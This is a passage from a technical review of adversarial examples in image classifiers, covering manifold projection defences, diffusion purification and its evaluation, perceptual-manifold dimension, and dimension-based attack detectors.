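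Much of this disagreement is about what counts as the manifold. In the two-axis example, axis 2 is off-manifold relative to a one-component approximation. But natural data vary along axis 2 and the classes differ along it, so an accurate description of the data would include it. The terms "non-robust feature" and "off-manifold" describe the same thing for such directions, and whether a direction is called off-manifold depends on how many components the analyst kept.

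The accounts conflict over why a network is sensitive to these directions. In the theory for exactly flat data, the cause is random starting weights, which differ between networks and contain no information about the classes. If perturbations exploited only these weights, they should behave like Nakkiran's, and a second network trained on them should learn nothing about clean images. A network trained on ordinary perturbations does learn something, so random starting weights cannot be the whole explanation for photographs. Useful information in low-variance directions is a better candidate, and it would also fit Mouton's finding that perturbations are largest along the middle principal components. The smallest perturbations for different images share a small set of directions, which *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) similarly attributes to simple, brittle features of the dataset.

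Combining the mislabelling experiment with PCA would test this directly. One could split each perturbation into parts along the top, middle and lowest components, make three datasets by adding only one part to each image, and train a separate network on each dataset. If the network trained with the middle part learned to classify clean photographs and the one trained with the lowest part did not, the middle components would contain the useful features, and sensitivity to the lowest ones would probably come from overfitting or untrained weights.

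## Projecting images back onto the manifold

If an adversarial perturbation fools a classifier by pushing an image off the data manifold, moving the image back should restore the correct label. Researchers have tried this with PCA subspaces and learned generative models, mostly as a practical defence. The results also provide evidence about the cause of the errors, but what they show depends on how much the attacker knows.

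An uninformed attacker perturbs the image to fool the classifier alone, and the defender then projects the result onto the approximate manifold. This test separated the two toy classifiers in the plane, and it can show why a particular perturbation worked. An informed attacker knows about the projection and looks for a perturbation that still fools the classifier afterwards. This attack shows whether other errors remain on the approximate manifold, and a defence is of little use unless it withstands it.

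A projection can pass the uninformed test even if it has nothing to do with the manifold. Attacks that minimise the size of the perturbation stop just past the decision boundary. Suppose an attack overshoots the boundary by 1% and the classifier is nearly linear there. Projecting the perturbation onto a random subspace with 95% of the dimensions removes about 5% of its effect, which is enough to restore the label. A restored label is therefore weak evidence that the manifold is responsible, unless a change of similar size unrelated to the manifold fails to restore it.

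### Keeping the top principal components

*Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* proposed two linear defences in 2017. One keeps only an image's coefficients on the top k principal components and trains the classifier on those. The other, called anti-whitening, keeps every component but exaggerates the differences in variance between them, so that the classifier relies less on the low-variance ones. Both follow from the paper's argument that attackers exploit the large weights that linear classifiers give to low-variance components. Attackers needed larger perturbations against these defences, although the gain for a convolutional network was marginal.

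A classifier that receives only the top k coefficients is unaffected by any movement perpendicular to their subspace, so even an informed attacker has to change the image within that subspace. If the classifier's gradient pointed in a random direction, this restriction would make the shortest adversarial perturbation √(n/k) times as long, where n is the number of pixels. For MNIST with k = 25, the factor is √(784/25) = 5.6.

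Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment on MNIST with 26 small fully connected networks, which used between 9 and 784 components. Networks with more than 25 components had an accuracy of at least 97%, and those with fewer did worse. The hardest network to fool used 25, and an informed attacker needed perturbations nearly three times as long to fool it as to fool the network that used all 784. But almost any ordinary convolutional network was even harder to fool, and an ordinary one was also more accurate, at 99.5%.

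This comparison mixes the effect of PCA with that of the architecture. A list of PCA coefficients has no spatial arrangement, so a convolutional network cannot use it. Carlini and Wagner therefore converted the coefficients back into images and trained convolutional networks on those. With at least 25 components, these networks reached 99% accuracy but were no harder to fool than one trained on the original digits.

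So small adversarial perturbations of MNIST digits do not require low-variance directions. This does not show why the original network made its errors, because Carlini and Wagner trained a new network for each k, and a new network may respond more strongly to the directions that remain. The difference between the architectures fits the theory of unchanged weights, since PCA removes the components on which a fully connected network keeps its random starting weights. Convolutional filters seem to have less of this problem, judging by the large margins that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found at frequencies missing from the training data. Nobody has tested whether unchanged weights explain the difference between the architectures.

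Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, compared ordinary PCA with sparse PCA, in which each component uses only a few pixels. Let W be the matrix of components and u the weights of a linear classifier on the features Wx. If m(x) is the score in favour of the correct label, no L∞ perturbation of size ε can change the label as long as

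m(x) > ε · ‖Wᵀu‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. A component of length 1 spread evenly over 784 pixels has a sum of 28, while one spread over 49 pixels has a sum of 7. For the same score, the second withstands changes four times as large. The L2 guarantee uses the ordinary length of Wᵀu instead, and concentrating a component of length 1 on fewer pixels does not shorten it.

In experiments on MNIST and a two-class version of CIFAR-10, small non-linear networks lost accuracy more slowly under attack with sparse PCA than with ordinary PCA, even though ordinary PCA fits the data more closely for a given number of components. This counts against the idea that the protection comes from returning images to the manifold.

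### Removing components from a single image

Gupte, Banburski and Poggio (2022), in *PCA as a defense against some adversaries*, instead applied PCA to each image separately, treating the 224 rows of an ImageNet photograph as 224 data points with 672 numbers each. They removed components one at a time, starting with the least important, until the network's prediction changed, then recorded how many components were left and how strongly the network favoured the new class. *Principal Component Properties of Adversarial Samples* (2019) had introduced this pair of numbers and used it to detect adversarial images with a success rate of 93.36%.

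Gupte and colleagues added a correction step. If the pair of numbers looks adversarial, the defence outputs the first new prediction instead of the original one. They tested this on 500 photographs with a ResNet-18, against attackers who did not know about the defence. For comparison, they measured how often the network's second choice for the attacked image was already correct:

| Attack | First new prediction correct | Second choice correct |
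|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's | 100% | 96.4% |
| Iterative gradient attack, size 0.01 | 55.5% | 10.2% |
| Iterative gradient attack, size 0.05 | 37.6% | 0.6% |
| DeepFool, two settings | 42–47% | 7–9% |
| One-step sign attack, size 0.03 | 28.1% | 6.4% |
| One-step sign attack, size 0.5 | 1.6% | 1.0% |

The perfect score against Carlini and Wagner's attack is the least informative result, because that attack raises the wrong class's score only slightly above the correct one's, and almost any disturbance could reverse the order. The results for the iterative attack and DeepFool are better evidence that removing components recovers something about the original image, because the classifier's second choice was rarely correct against those attacks. But Gupte and colleagues did not compare their method with blurring or noise of the same size.

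The method also has little to do with the data manifold. Its components come from a single photograph, so they describe patterns that recur across the rows of that picture, and removing the weakest ones simplifies it. When the method is used as a defence, every false alarm on a correctly classified photograph also produces an error. Gupte and colleagues suspect that an informed attacker could bypass it.

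### Autoencoders and GANs

Learned models allow projection onto a curved manifold. An autoencoder projects an image by encoding and decoding it. A generative adversarial network (GAN) has no encoder, so Defense-GAN, a method from 2018, searches for the latent code whose output is closest to the attacked image,

z* = argmin ‖G(z) − x‖²

and passes G(z*) to the classifier. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, compared several projections of this kind with their own diffusion method, DiffPure. The classifier had to decide whether a face wore glasses, and the attacker could change each pixel by 16/255:

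| Projection | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 99.4% | 0.0% |
| GAN, code found by search | 97.8% | 10.8% |
| GAN, encoder followed by search | 99.4% | 26.4% |
| GAN, encoder only | 94.0% | 75.0% |
| Diffusion model | 93.8% | 90.6% |

The two methods that protected the classifier best also reduced its accuracy on unaltered faces the most. A model flexible enough to reproduce any photograph closely can also reproduce the perturbation, while a stricter model discards details that the classifier needs along with the perturbation. If a model described natural faces exactly, projection would remove the perturbation without reducing accuracy on unaltered faces.

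### Diffusion purification

DiffPure has three steps:

1. Add noise to the image x, giving √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε, where ε is standard normal noise and α is between 0 and 1.
2. Run a diffusion model's denoising process from that noise level back to zero.
3. Classify the result with an ordinary network.

The added noise is much larger than the perturbation. At the setting for CIFAR-10, with the usual noise schedule, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.17 per pixel value relative to the image, which gives it a total length of about 9. A perturbation within the usual L∞ limit has a length of at most 1.7. More noise hides the perturbation better but also destroys more of the image.

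Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and adversarial images closer together. Noise has this effect on any two distributions, and the result does not guarantee that the denoiser returns an image of the right class. Their second theorem bounds the distance between the purified image and the clean original. The bound is the length of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with the amount of noise. It is therefore lowest when the method adds no noise and leaves the adversarial image unchanged, so it does not show that purification undoes an attack.

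In the first measurements, DiffPure outperformed adversarial training. With a WideResNet-28-10, a common convolutional network, it had a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 at the usual L∞ limit. The best adversarially trained network of the same design reached 65.24% without extra training data. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255 and a ResNet-50, the figures were 40.93% for DiffPure and 37.89% for adversarial training. DiffPure also did not depend on knowing the type of attack in advance. A ResNet-50 trained against L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 had an accuracy of 19.2% under L2 attacks of size 1, compared with 70.9% for DiffPure.

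### Stronger evaluation

These numbers were too high because the attacks were too weak. An informed attacker needs the gradient through dozens of denoising steps, which takes a lot of memory. The gradient also changes with every draw of the noise. Nie and colleagues approximated it by solving a second differential equation. Later evaluators calculated it more accurately and averaged it over several draws.

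*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) recommended ways to make tests more reliable, and *DiffAttack* (2023) and *ADBM* (2024) developed stronger attacks. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured robust accuracy of 55.96% with ten noise draws per step, and 48.93% with twenty draws and ten times as many steps. The table shows each paper's lowest figure for DiffPure on CIFAR-10. The larger network is a WideResNet-70-16.

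| Evaluation | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | 70.6% | 71.3% |
| *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* | 46.8% | 51.1% |
| *DiffAttack* | 46.9% | 45.3% |
| *ADBM* | – | 45.8% |
| Liu and colleagues | 48.9% | – |

By 2021, adversarially trained networks had reached 68.56% with extra training data. Standard diffusion purification is well below that, and any later progress in adversarial training widens the gap.

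Liu and colleagues narrowed the gap by training the denoiser on adversarial perturbations as well as random noise. This raised DiffPure's accuracy under attack from 55.96% to 62.11%, and a newer diffusion model with the larger classifier reached 69.63%. Under the more thorough attack, the 62.11% fell to 55.76%. If the best system lost as much, its accuracy would be about 63%, still below that of the adversarially trained networks of 2021.

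The robustness figures from 2025 and 2026 still depend heavily on the attack. Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, measured 71.9% for one diffusion purifier when the attacker used a single noise draw at each step and 59.3% when the attacker averaged over several draws. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) notes that AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks for ranking defences, tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion purifiers, but still uses it, with complete gradients, to compare results with adversarial training.

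*TARO* (2026) reports a robust accuracy of 0.0% for two standard diffusion purifiers on CIFAR-10, under a 2025 attack that makes smooth, low-frequency changes. The attack is designed to keep the image looking similar to the original but does not follow the usual pixel limits, so this result is not directly comparable with the figures above. *TARO*'s own purifier was substantially more robust in the same test, which used only 64 images in each of three trials.

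Tests are this small because they take so much computation. *Keep It Real* (2025) reported that one successful attack on a purifier with only nine denoising steps ran at 16 images per day on an A100, a data-centre processor. With so little searching for adversarial examples, the measured robust accuracies may be well above the true ones.

### The role of randomness

Purification could protect a classifier by returning images to the manifold, by making its behaviour unpredictable, or by removing fine detail. Nie and colleagues found early evidence for the role of unpredictability. When they replaced the random denoising process with a deterministic one, robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%.

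Liu and colleagues separated the effect of the noise itself from the effect of its unpredictability by telling the attacker which random numbers the purifier would draw. The purifier still added as much noise, so this knowledge should have made little difference if the noise protected the classifier by masking the perturbation. But with a deterministic denoiser, the defence lost almost all its robustness once the attacker knew the noise from the first step. With a random denoiser, it kept much of its robustness until the attacker also knew the noise from the second step.

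Yuezhang and Wei reached a similar result by using the same random numbers during the attack and the test. Robust accuracy fell from 71.9% to 23.7% on CIFAR-10, and from 63.7% to 29.5% on ImageNet. Attacks computed with different random numbers pointed in almost unrelated directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.08. Averaging the gradient over many draws gave a direction whose similarity to the best one for a particular draw was only 0.17.

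They describe the lost robustness as an artefact of poor gradients, but part of that robustness may have been real. If the best attack directions for every pair of random draws have a similarity of 0.08, no single perturbation can have an average similarity above √0.08 = 0.28 with them, however accurately the attacker calculates the average. A purifier that keeps its random numbers secret would then gain some protection, but from changing the vulnerable direction at every use rather than from returning images to the manifold.

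### How purification shrinks a perturbation

Some robustness remains when the attacker knows the random numbers. On CIFAR-10 it was 23.7%, compared with 0% for a classifier with no purifier. Yuezhang and Wei tested whether this is because the purifier recovers the original image, and found that it moves adversarial images further from the originals. The average L2 distance rose from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 afterwards. Images with random noise instead of an adversarial perturbation also ended up further away.

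The purified image could still lie on the manifold despite its greater distance from the original, since it could be a different natural image. But purification cannot be a projection in the strict sense of moving to the nearest point on the manifold. If the original lies on the manifold, the nearest point to the attacked image is at most ‖δ‖ from the attacked image, and so at most 2‖δ‖ from the original. Here that bound is 2.15, while the purified image is 3.64 from the original.

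The purified images had a lower FID score than the attacked images, meaning that as a group they more closely resembled natural images. But across purification methods and noise levels, a lower FID score did not consistently correspond to higher robustness.

The size of the remaining perturbation predicted robustness much better. With the random numbers fixed, Yuezhang and Wei compared a purified clean image with a purified perturbed one and defined the compression rate as

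‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖ / ‖η‖

where f is the purifier and η a small perturbation. At the usual noise level, the rate was 0.23, so the classifier sees a perturbation less than a quarter as long as the attacker's. The rate falls as the purifier adds more noise:

| Noise steps | Compression rate | Robust accuracy with fixed random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 0.30 | 8.6% |
| 100 | 0.23 | 23.7% |
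| 150 | 0.20 | 35.3% |

They predicted robust accuracy from the compression rate and the bare classifier's distances to its decision boundary. With 100 steps, the prediction was 26.0%, close to the measured 23.7%. For two other denoising methods, they predicted 40.9% and 10.6%, and measured 34.9% and 10.9%. So most of the robustness that does not depend on randomness comes from shrinking the perturbation.

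Yuezhang and Wei explain the shrinking with a model in which the data are normally distributed. A denoising step of size h multiplies a perturbation along a component of variance λ by 1 − h/λ, so low-variance directions shrink most. Over a full run of a random denoiser, the steps combine to a factor of about

λ / (λ + σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the added noise. This is a gradual version of PCA projection, which multiplies the top k components by 1 and the rest by 0.

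In the earlier estimates for CIFAR-10, the average standard deviation was 0.29 for the middle components, roughly 15 to 660, and 0.028 for the lowest ones. With σ = 0.17, the denoiser keeps about 74% of a perturbation along a typical middle component but only 3% along one of the lowest. For random noise, the predicted overall factor is about 0.35, not far from the measured 0.23. A flat approximation of the data may therefore explain much of the shrinking, even without the curvature the diffusion model has learned.

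Low-variance directions are both off-manifold and full of fine detail, so it is difficult to distinguish a return to the manifold from a loss of detail. Some of the lost detail matters for classification. In Liu and colleagues' tests, purification lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 95.1% to between 86% and 92%, depending on the purifier. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) likewise finds that purifiers mostly smooth perturbations into consistent directions and rarely restore the classifier's original response. The success of low-frequency attacks is also consistent with smoothing, because these attacks use directions that a denoiser largely preserves.

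### When projection fails

If projecting an adversarial image onto the manifold does not restore the correct label, this counts most strongly against the off-manifold account when the attacker did not know about the projection and the manifold is known exactly. If the projected image still has its original class but the classifier mislabels it, the classifier makes an error on the manifold within 2‖δ‖ of the original image, and leaving the manifold cannot explain that error. The test is less clean for photographs because their manifold has to be approximated. A PCA subspace may retain part of the perturbation or discard detail that the classifier needs, so one also has to check that the classifier still recognises unattacked images after projection.

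A generative model can also fail by turning an attacked image of a cat into a convincing image of a dog. The classifier then correctly answers "dog", but the model has projected the image to the wrong point on the manifold. Diffusion purifiers are themselves neural networks, so an attacker who knows the defense can search for inputs that cause this error.

If an informed attacker succeeds, the defence is insecure, but the original perturbation may still have worked by leaving the manifold. Consider a classifier that combines the faults of the two toy examples by using the sign of x₁ + 10x₂ − 0.9. All the data lie on the horizontal axis, and the correct label depends on the sign of x₁. The shortest perturbation that fools the classifier at (1, 0) is almost vertical and has length 0.01. Projecting the perturbed point back onto the axis restores the right label, so this error did come from leaving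 the manifold. An informed attacker can still fool the classifier by moving the point 0.1 to the left, which is ten times the length of the original perturbation.

The increase in the attack's length is therefore more informative than whether the attack eventually succeeds. For Carlini and Wagner's fully connected network, the length increased by a factor of nearly 3, about half the factor that a random 25-dimensional subspace would give for a fixed network with a randomly oriented gradient. For their convolutional network, the length did not increase.

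## The dimension of what a classifier accepts

Unlike most of the accounts so far, which start from the shape of the data, Salvatore and colleagues started from the classifier. They measured the set of all images that it confidently labels "cat", for example, whether or not they look like cats. They argue that this set has so many dimensions that it passes close to every possible image, so an attacker can always make a small change to a photograph of a dog that leads the classifier to confidently label it "cat".

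### Perceptual manifolds

They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class. If p(c | x) is the probability that the network gives to class c for an image x with n pixel values, the set is

{ x in [0, 1]ⁿ : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

Each sample starts as noise, with every pixel value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The procedure repeatedly moves the image in the direction that raises log p(c | x) fastest, resetting any value outside the permitted range, until p(c | x) passes 0.9. Salvatore and colleagues collected up to a million samples per set and estimated each set's dimension with the participation ratio and the two-nearest-neighbour method.

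| Network | Pixel values (n) | Participation ratio, accepted images | Participation ratio, natural images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CLIP, small images | 3,072 | about 2,650 | about 10 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |
| Standard ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |

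CLIP is a model trained to match images with captions. It has no fixed classes, so its perceptual manifold for a caption contains the images whose similarity to that caption is at least 0.6. This threshold is strict, since natural photographs of cats score only about 0.3 for "an image of a cat". For ImageNet networks, the threshold was a probability of 0.8. CLIP's ratio was just as high for a caption of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

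If high dimension causes adversarial vulnerability, more robust networks should accept lower-dimensional sets of inputs. Salvatore and colleagues found this pattern across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, and again on ImageNet. Samples from standard networks look like noise, as do samples from a network with 43% robust accuracy, whose ratios ranged from about 1,400 to 3,000. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the ratios for horses, dogs and deer were 140, 133 and 80, and some samples resembled the animals.

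### An ellipsoid in a cube

To connect dimension with distance, Salvatore and colleagues modelled the accepted set as a filled k-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre and orientation in the cube of all images. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

(n − k)/6 + max(0, √(k/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The formula follows from the fact that each coordinate of the difference between two random points in the cube has variance 1/6. The n − k coordinates perpendicular to the ellipsoid contribute (n − k)/6. Within the ellipsoid's own k directions, the image is about √(k/6) from the centre, and only the part beyond the radius R counts.

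They drew the radii evenly between 6 and 30, which makes R about 19.3. The last two rows of the table use smaller radii for comparison.

| Dimension k | R | Expected squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.3 | 510 |
| 3,060 | 19.3 | 13 |
| 3,072 | 19.3 | 11 |
| 3,072 | 5 | 311 |
| 3,072 | 1 | 468 |

The distance to the ellipsoid depends on its radii as well as its dimension. When the radii are large, raising the dimension brings the ellipsoid much closer, as the argument requires. But a full-dimensional ellipsoid with radii of 1 is nearly as far away as a 10-dimensional one with large radii.

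Even the smallest distance in the table is too large for an ordinary attack. The usual L∞ limit of 8/255 allows a squared length of at most 3. For the full-dimensional ellipsoid, the formula gives 11, and Salvatore and colleagues give about 50. The model shows how distance can shrink as the dimension grows, but with these radii it does not produce adversarial examples within the limit.

For real networks, they measured how far the procedure moved each noise image. The squared distance was about 600 for the sets with the lowest participation ratios and fell towards zero for those with the highest. Starting from natural images gave slightly shorter distances. These distances are upper bounds on the distance to the nearest accepted image, because the procedure may not find that image.

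### What the participation ratio measures

A set defined by a confidence threshold normally has the full dimension n of the input space. A network's output changes continuously with its input, so if the probability is above 0.9 at some image, it is also above 0.9 in a small n-dimensional ball around that image. A non-empty perceptual manifold on CIFAR-10 therefore has intrinsic dimension 3,072 whether the network is robust or fragile, so this dimension cannot explain why one network is more robust than another.

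The two-nearest-neighbour estimates were at least 500 for the standard network and about 150 for the most robust ones. Salvatore and colleagues found that the estimates were still rising with the logarithm of the sample size at a million samples. The sets all have dimension 3,072, so both estimates are too low, and the difference between them reflects how the samples are distributed.

The set of images that people would call cats is also full-dimensional, because people still recognise a cat in a photograph after faint noise is added. The natural photographs used for comparison are only a small part of that set.

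This mismatch matters less for the participation ratio, which largely ignores directions with little variance. Assuming the earlier estimate of 192 for the total variance of CIFAR-10 and a ratio of 10 for the photographs, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel would raise the ratio only to about 13. Noise as strong as the images' contrast, 0.25, would raise it to about 40, still far below 3,060. But people also recognise drawings, silhouettes and cats against unusual backgrounds, and nobody has measured the ratio for all the images they would accept.

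A more serious problem is that the ratio depends on where the search starts. For N samples of pure noise, the expected participation ratio is about

N · n / (N + n)

With a million samples, this is 3,063 for CIFAR-10 and about 130,800 for ImageNet, almost exactly what Salvatore and colleagues report for the standard networks. The samples from those networks are about as spread out as the noise they started from. This is expected if a small change to the noise is enough to make a standard network 90% confident, because the procedure stops at that point.

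Suppose each search started instead from an image of a single random colour. Such images vary in only three directions, one for each colour channel. If small changes to the images were again enough, the participation ratio would be close to 3, even though the network and its perceptual manifold had not changed.

The method itself therefore creates part of the link between dimension and distance. Short moves preserve the noise and its high participation ratio, while long moves replace some of the noise with patterns that the network associates with the class, which lowers the ratio if the samples share these patterns.

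A high ratio also does not show that the set has a large volume. Salvatore and colleagues infer from the gap in dimension that networks accept exponentially many images that people would not. Such images are probably extremely common, as they claim, but the ratio does not establish this. No image can have a probability above 0.9 for two classes, so the ten CIFAR-10 sets do not overlap, and each fills on average at most a tenth of the cube. Their volumes could be far smaller without changing the ratio.

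Finally, a classifier can have a high participation ratio and still be very robust. Suppose all natural images are either completely black (0) or completely white (1), and the classifier labels images by average brightness. No change of less than 0.5 per pixel can alter the label of either image. If the classifier is 90% confident in "white" once the average exceeds 0.6, the search can reach that confidence by brightening the noise by only about 0.1 per pixel. The resulting samples vary in nearly all 3,072 directions, while the natural images of the class are a single point. Robustness therefore does not require low dimension in general, though it may for more complicated classes.

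### Which way the cause runs

The correlation across the 18 networks could arise because a smaller perceptual manifold makes a network robust, or because adversarial training makes a network robust and also changes the samples. None of the networks was trained specifically to have a low-dimensional set, so the comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The confidence threshold also affects the two kinds of network differently. Standard networks often give the correct class a probability of 95% or more on CIFAR-10 test images, but robust ones give only 60–70% even when they are right. A threshold of 0.9 therefore excludes typical photographs from a robust network's perceptual manifold. The search has to continue until the network assigns the image a higher class probability than it gives most real examples. This requires longer moves and probably lowers the participation ratio.

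Confidence can also change without affecting robustness. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by 2 before converting them to probabilities makes it more confident but changes no labels, so its robust accuracy stays the same. But its perceptual manifold grows, and the search stops earlier. Repeating the comparison with a threshold matched to each network's usual confidence would show how much of the correlation remains. Testing for cause and effect would require training networks to reduce the dimension directly and then attacking them.

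Salvatore and colleagues compared the top principal components of the accepted samples with those that explain 90% of the variance in natural images. The two subspaces were no better aligned than chance for standard networks, and only slightly better aligned for the most robust ones. The sets of inputs that robust networks accept are thus more concentrated, but hardly at all around the flat subspace that best describes natural images.

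An earlier study by some of the same researchers found a correlation in the opposite direction. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) started from a training image of one class and searched a random flat subspace through it for an image that the network would assign to a different target class. The dimension of the smallest subspace in which the search reliably reached a probability of 50% gives the codimension of the accepted set. Fewer than 72 dimensions were enough for every CIFAR-10 class, so each accepted set had more than 3,000 of the 3,072 input dimensions.

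In that study, networks with higher-dimensional sets were more accurate and more robust to random noise and common image corruptions. The exception was averaging the outputs of several networks, which improved accuracy but lowered the dimension. Dimension also rose with training set size and network width, and fell when the labels were random.

The two results need not contradict each other, because Fort and colleagues tested resistance to random damage rather than to attacks, and they defined dimension differently. Their measure is also high for simple robust classifiers. A linear classifier with two classes assigns each class half of the space, and almost any straight line crosses from one half to the other. A one-dimensional subspace is therefore enough to reach either class, so the measured dimension is n − 1 however robust the classifier is.

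In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether robust networks perceive images as people do. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the same two classes. The study's four classifiers agreed with individual participants 48.6–51.3% of the time, while the majority answer of the other participants matched those individuals' answers 85.0–86.8% of the time.

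The average is about 50% by design, because the two classifiers give opposite answers on each picture, so exactly one of them agrees with any given participant. The more informative result is that none of the four did clearly better than the rest. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. These agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The study did not measure perceptual manifolds, but its result suggests that a few recognisable samples from a robust network are weak evidence that it divides images into classes as people do.

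### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Another approach estimates the dimension of the data around a single input. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, proposed that this number is higher around adversarial examples. If F(r) is the share of the data within distance r of the input, the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is the limit, as r shrinks to zero, of

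LID(r) = r · F′(r) / F(r)

The formula gives k when the data are spread evenly over a k-dimensional surface through the input. Ma and colleagues estimated LID from the distances to the nearest natural images, using nearly the same maximum-likelihood estimator that Pope and colleagues used for whole datasets. They expected LID to be higher for adversarial examples because these lie just off the manifold and have neighbours from several manifolds.

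A flat example shows how large this effect should be. Place an input at height h above a k-dimensional sheet of evenly spread data, and let s be the distance along the sheet to its neighbours. Then F(r) is proportional to (r² − h²) to the power k/2, and

LID(r) = k · (1 + h²/s²)

The value rises noticeably only if the input's height is comparable to the distance between data points. If the nearest CIFAR-10 image is at a distance of 8, as estimated earlier, an L2 attack of size 0.5 raises the value by only 0.4%, which is far too small to detect.

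This agrees with what Ma and colleagues found inside a CIFAR-10 network. LID did not distinguish adversarial images from natural ones in the pixels or the convolutional layers, but it did in the fully connected layers near the end, most clearly at the output. By then the network has amplified the perturbation, so the adversarial image can be far from natural images relative to the spacing between them. Images with random noise of the same L2 size had nearly the same output LID as clean images, as expected, since such noise hardly affects the output.

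Ma and colleagues trained a detector on the LID estimates from all layers, each calculated from a batch of 100 natural images. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC ranged from 82% for a one-step attack to nearly 100% for an iterative one, and was 99% for Carlini and Wagner's attack. They also tried an attack designed to keep LID low, which failed at least 95.7% of the time.

The detector nevertheless failed against a simpler change to the attack. Carlini and Wagner's method has a setting for the margin by which the wrong class's score must exceed the others. Ma and colleagues had used a margin of zero. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, raised the margin and retrained the detector on examples with the same margin. On CIFAR-10, the detection rate fell from 89% at a margin of 0 to 65% at 10 and 40% at 40. When trained on a mixture of margins, the detector caught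 fewer than half of the examples at every margin.

Examples made on a different network were also hard to detect. In one test on MNIST, the detector caught 31% of them, although the target network classified fewer than 2% of them correctly. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) also reported that high-confidence adversarial examples get past the detector even when the attacker does not try to evade it.

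These failures suggest that the detector responds mainly to how close an example is to the decision boundary. An attack with no margin stops just past the boundary, where the network's internal responses fall between those typical of the two classes. An attack with a large margin probably produces responses similar to those for natural images of the wrong class, so their LID looks normal. Both examples can be equally far from the data manifold in pixel space.

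### The dimension of gradients

Razmjoo, Sharifian and Bagheri Shouraki (2025), in *GradID*, compared the intrinsic dimension of gradients for natural and adversarial images. They used gradients with respect to the network's weights, which describe how training on an image would change those weights. They argue that the loss changes sharply around adversarial examples, which forces the gradients into fewer directions, and they found a lower intrinsic dimension for adversarial images. The LID result was the reverse, but the two do not conflict, because GradID measures the dimension of a set of gradients and LID measures the dimension of an image's neighbourhood within a layer.

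GradID tests an image by adding the image's gradient to a reference set of gradients from natural images and estimating the dimension again. It flags the image if the new estimate falls outside the 10th to 90th percentile range for clean images. On CIFAR-10, it detected between 92.7% and 100% of adversarial examples from five attacks. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, it detected between 85.4% and 95.3%.

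The thresholds behind these rates also put about 20% of clean images outside the accepted range, which makes the rates less impressive. Razmjoo and colleagues do not report the false-alarm rate in their comparison with other detectors, and a detector can always catch more attacks by raising more false alarms.

The published procedure also calculates the gradient using the image's true label, which a detector would not normally know. For the weights of the last layer, the gradient is

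(p − y) hᵀ

where p is the list of predicted probabilities, y has a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere, and h is the input to that layer. If a two-class network gives the true class a probability of 99%, p − y has length 0.014. If an attack reduces that probability to 1%, the length is 1.4, a hundred times greater. The gradient therefore already contains the information that the network is wrong, and anyone who had the true label could simply compare it with the prediction.

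Using true labels makes more sense in another experiment by Razmjoo and colleagues, in which several clients send a server batches of gradients calculated from labelled images. The average length of the gradients often failed to separate natural from adversarial batches, while their dimension separated them with over 95% accuracy on SVHN. Dimension may therefore add information beyond length. But they tested mainly attacks that were not designed to evade the detector, and they ran Carlini and Wagner's attack with a margin of 2, whereas the LID detector missed most adversarial examples at margins of 20 to 40.
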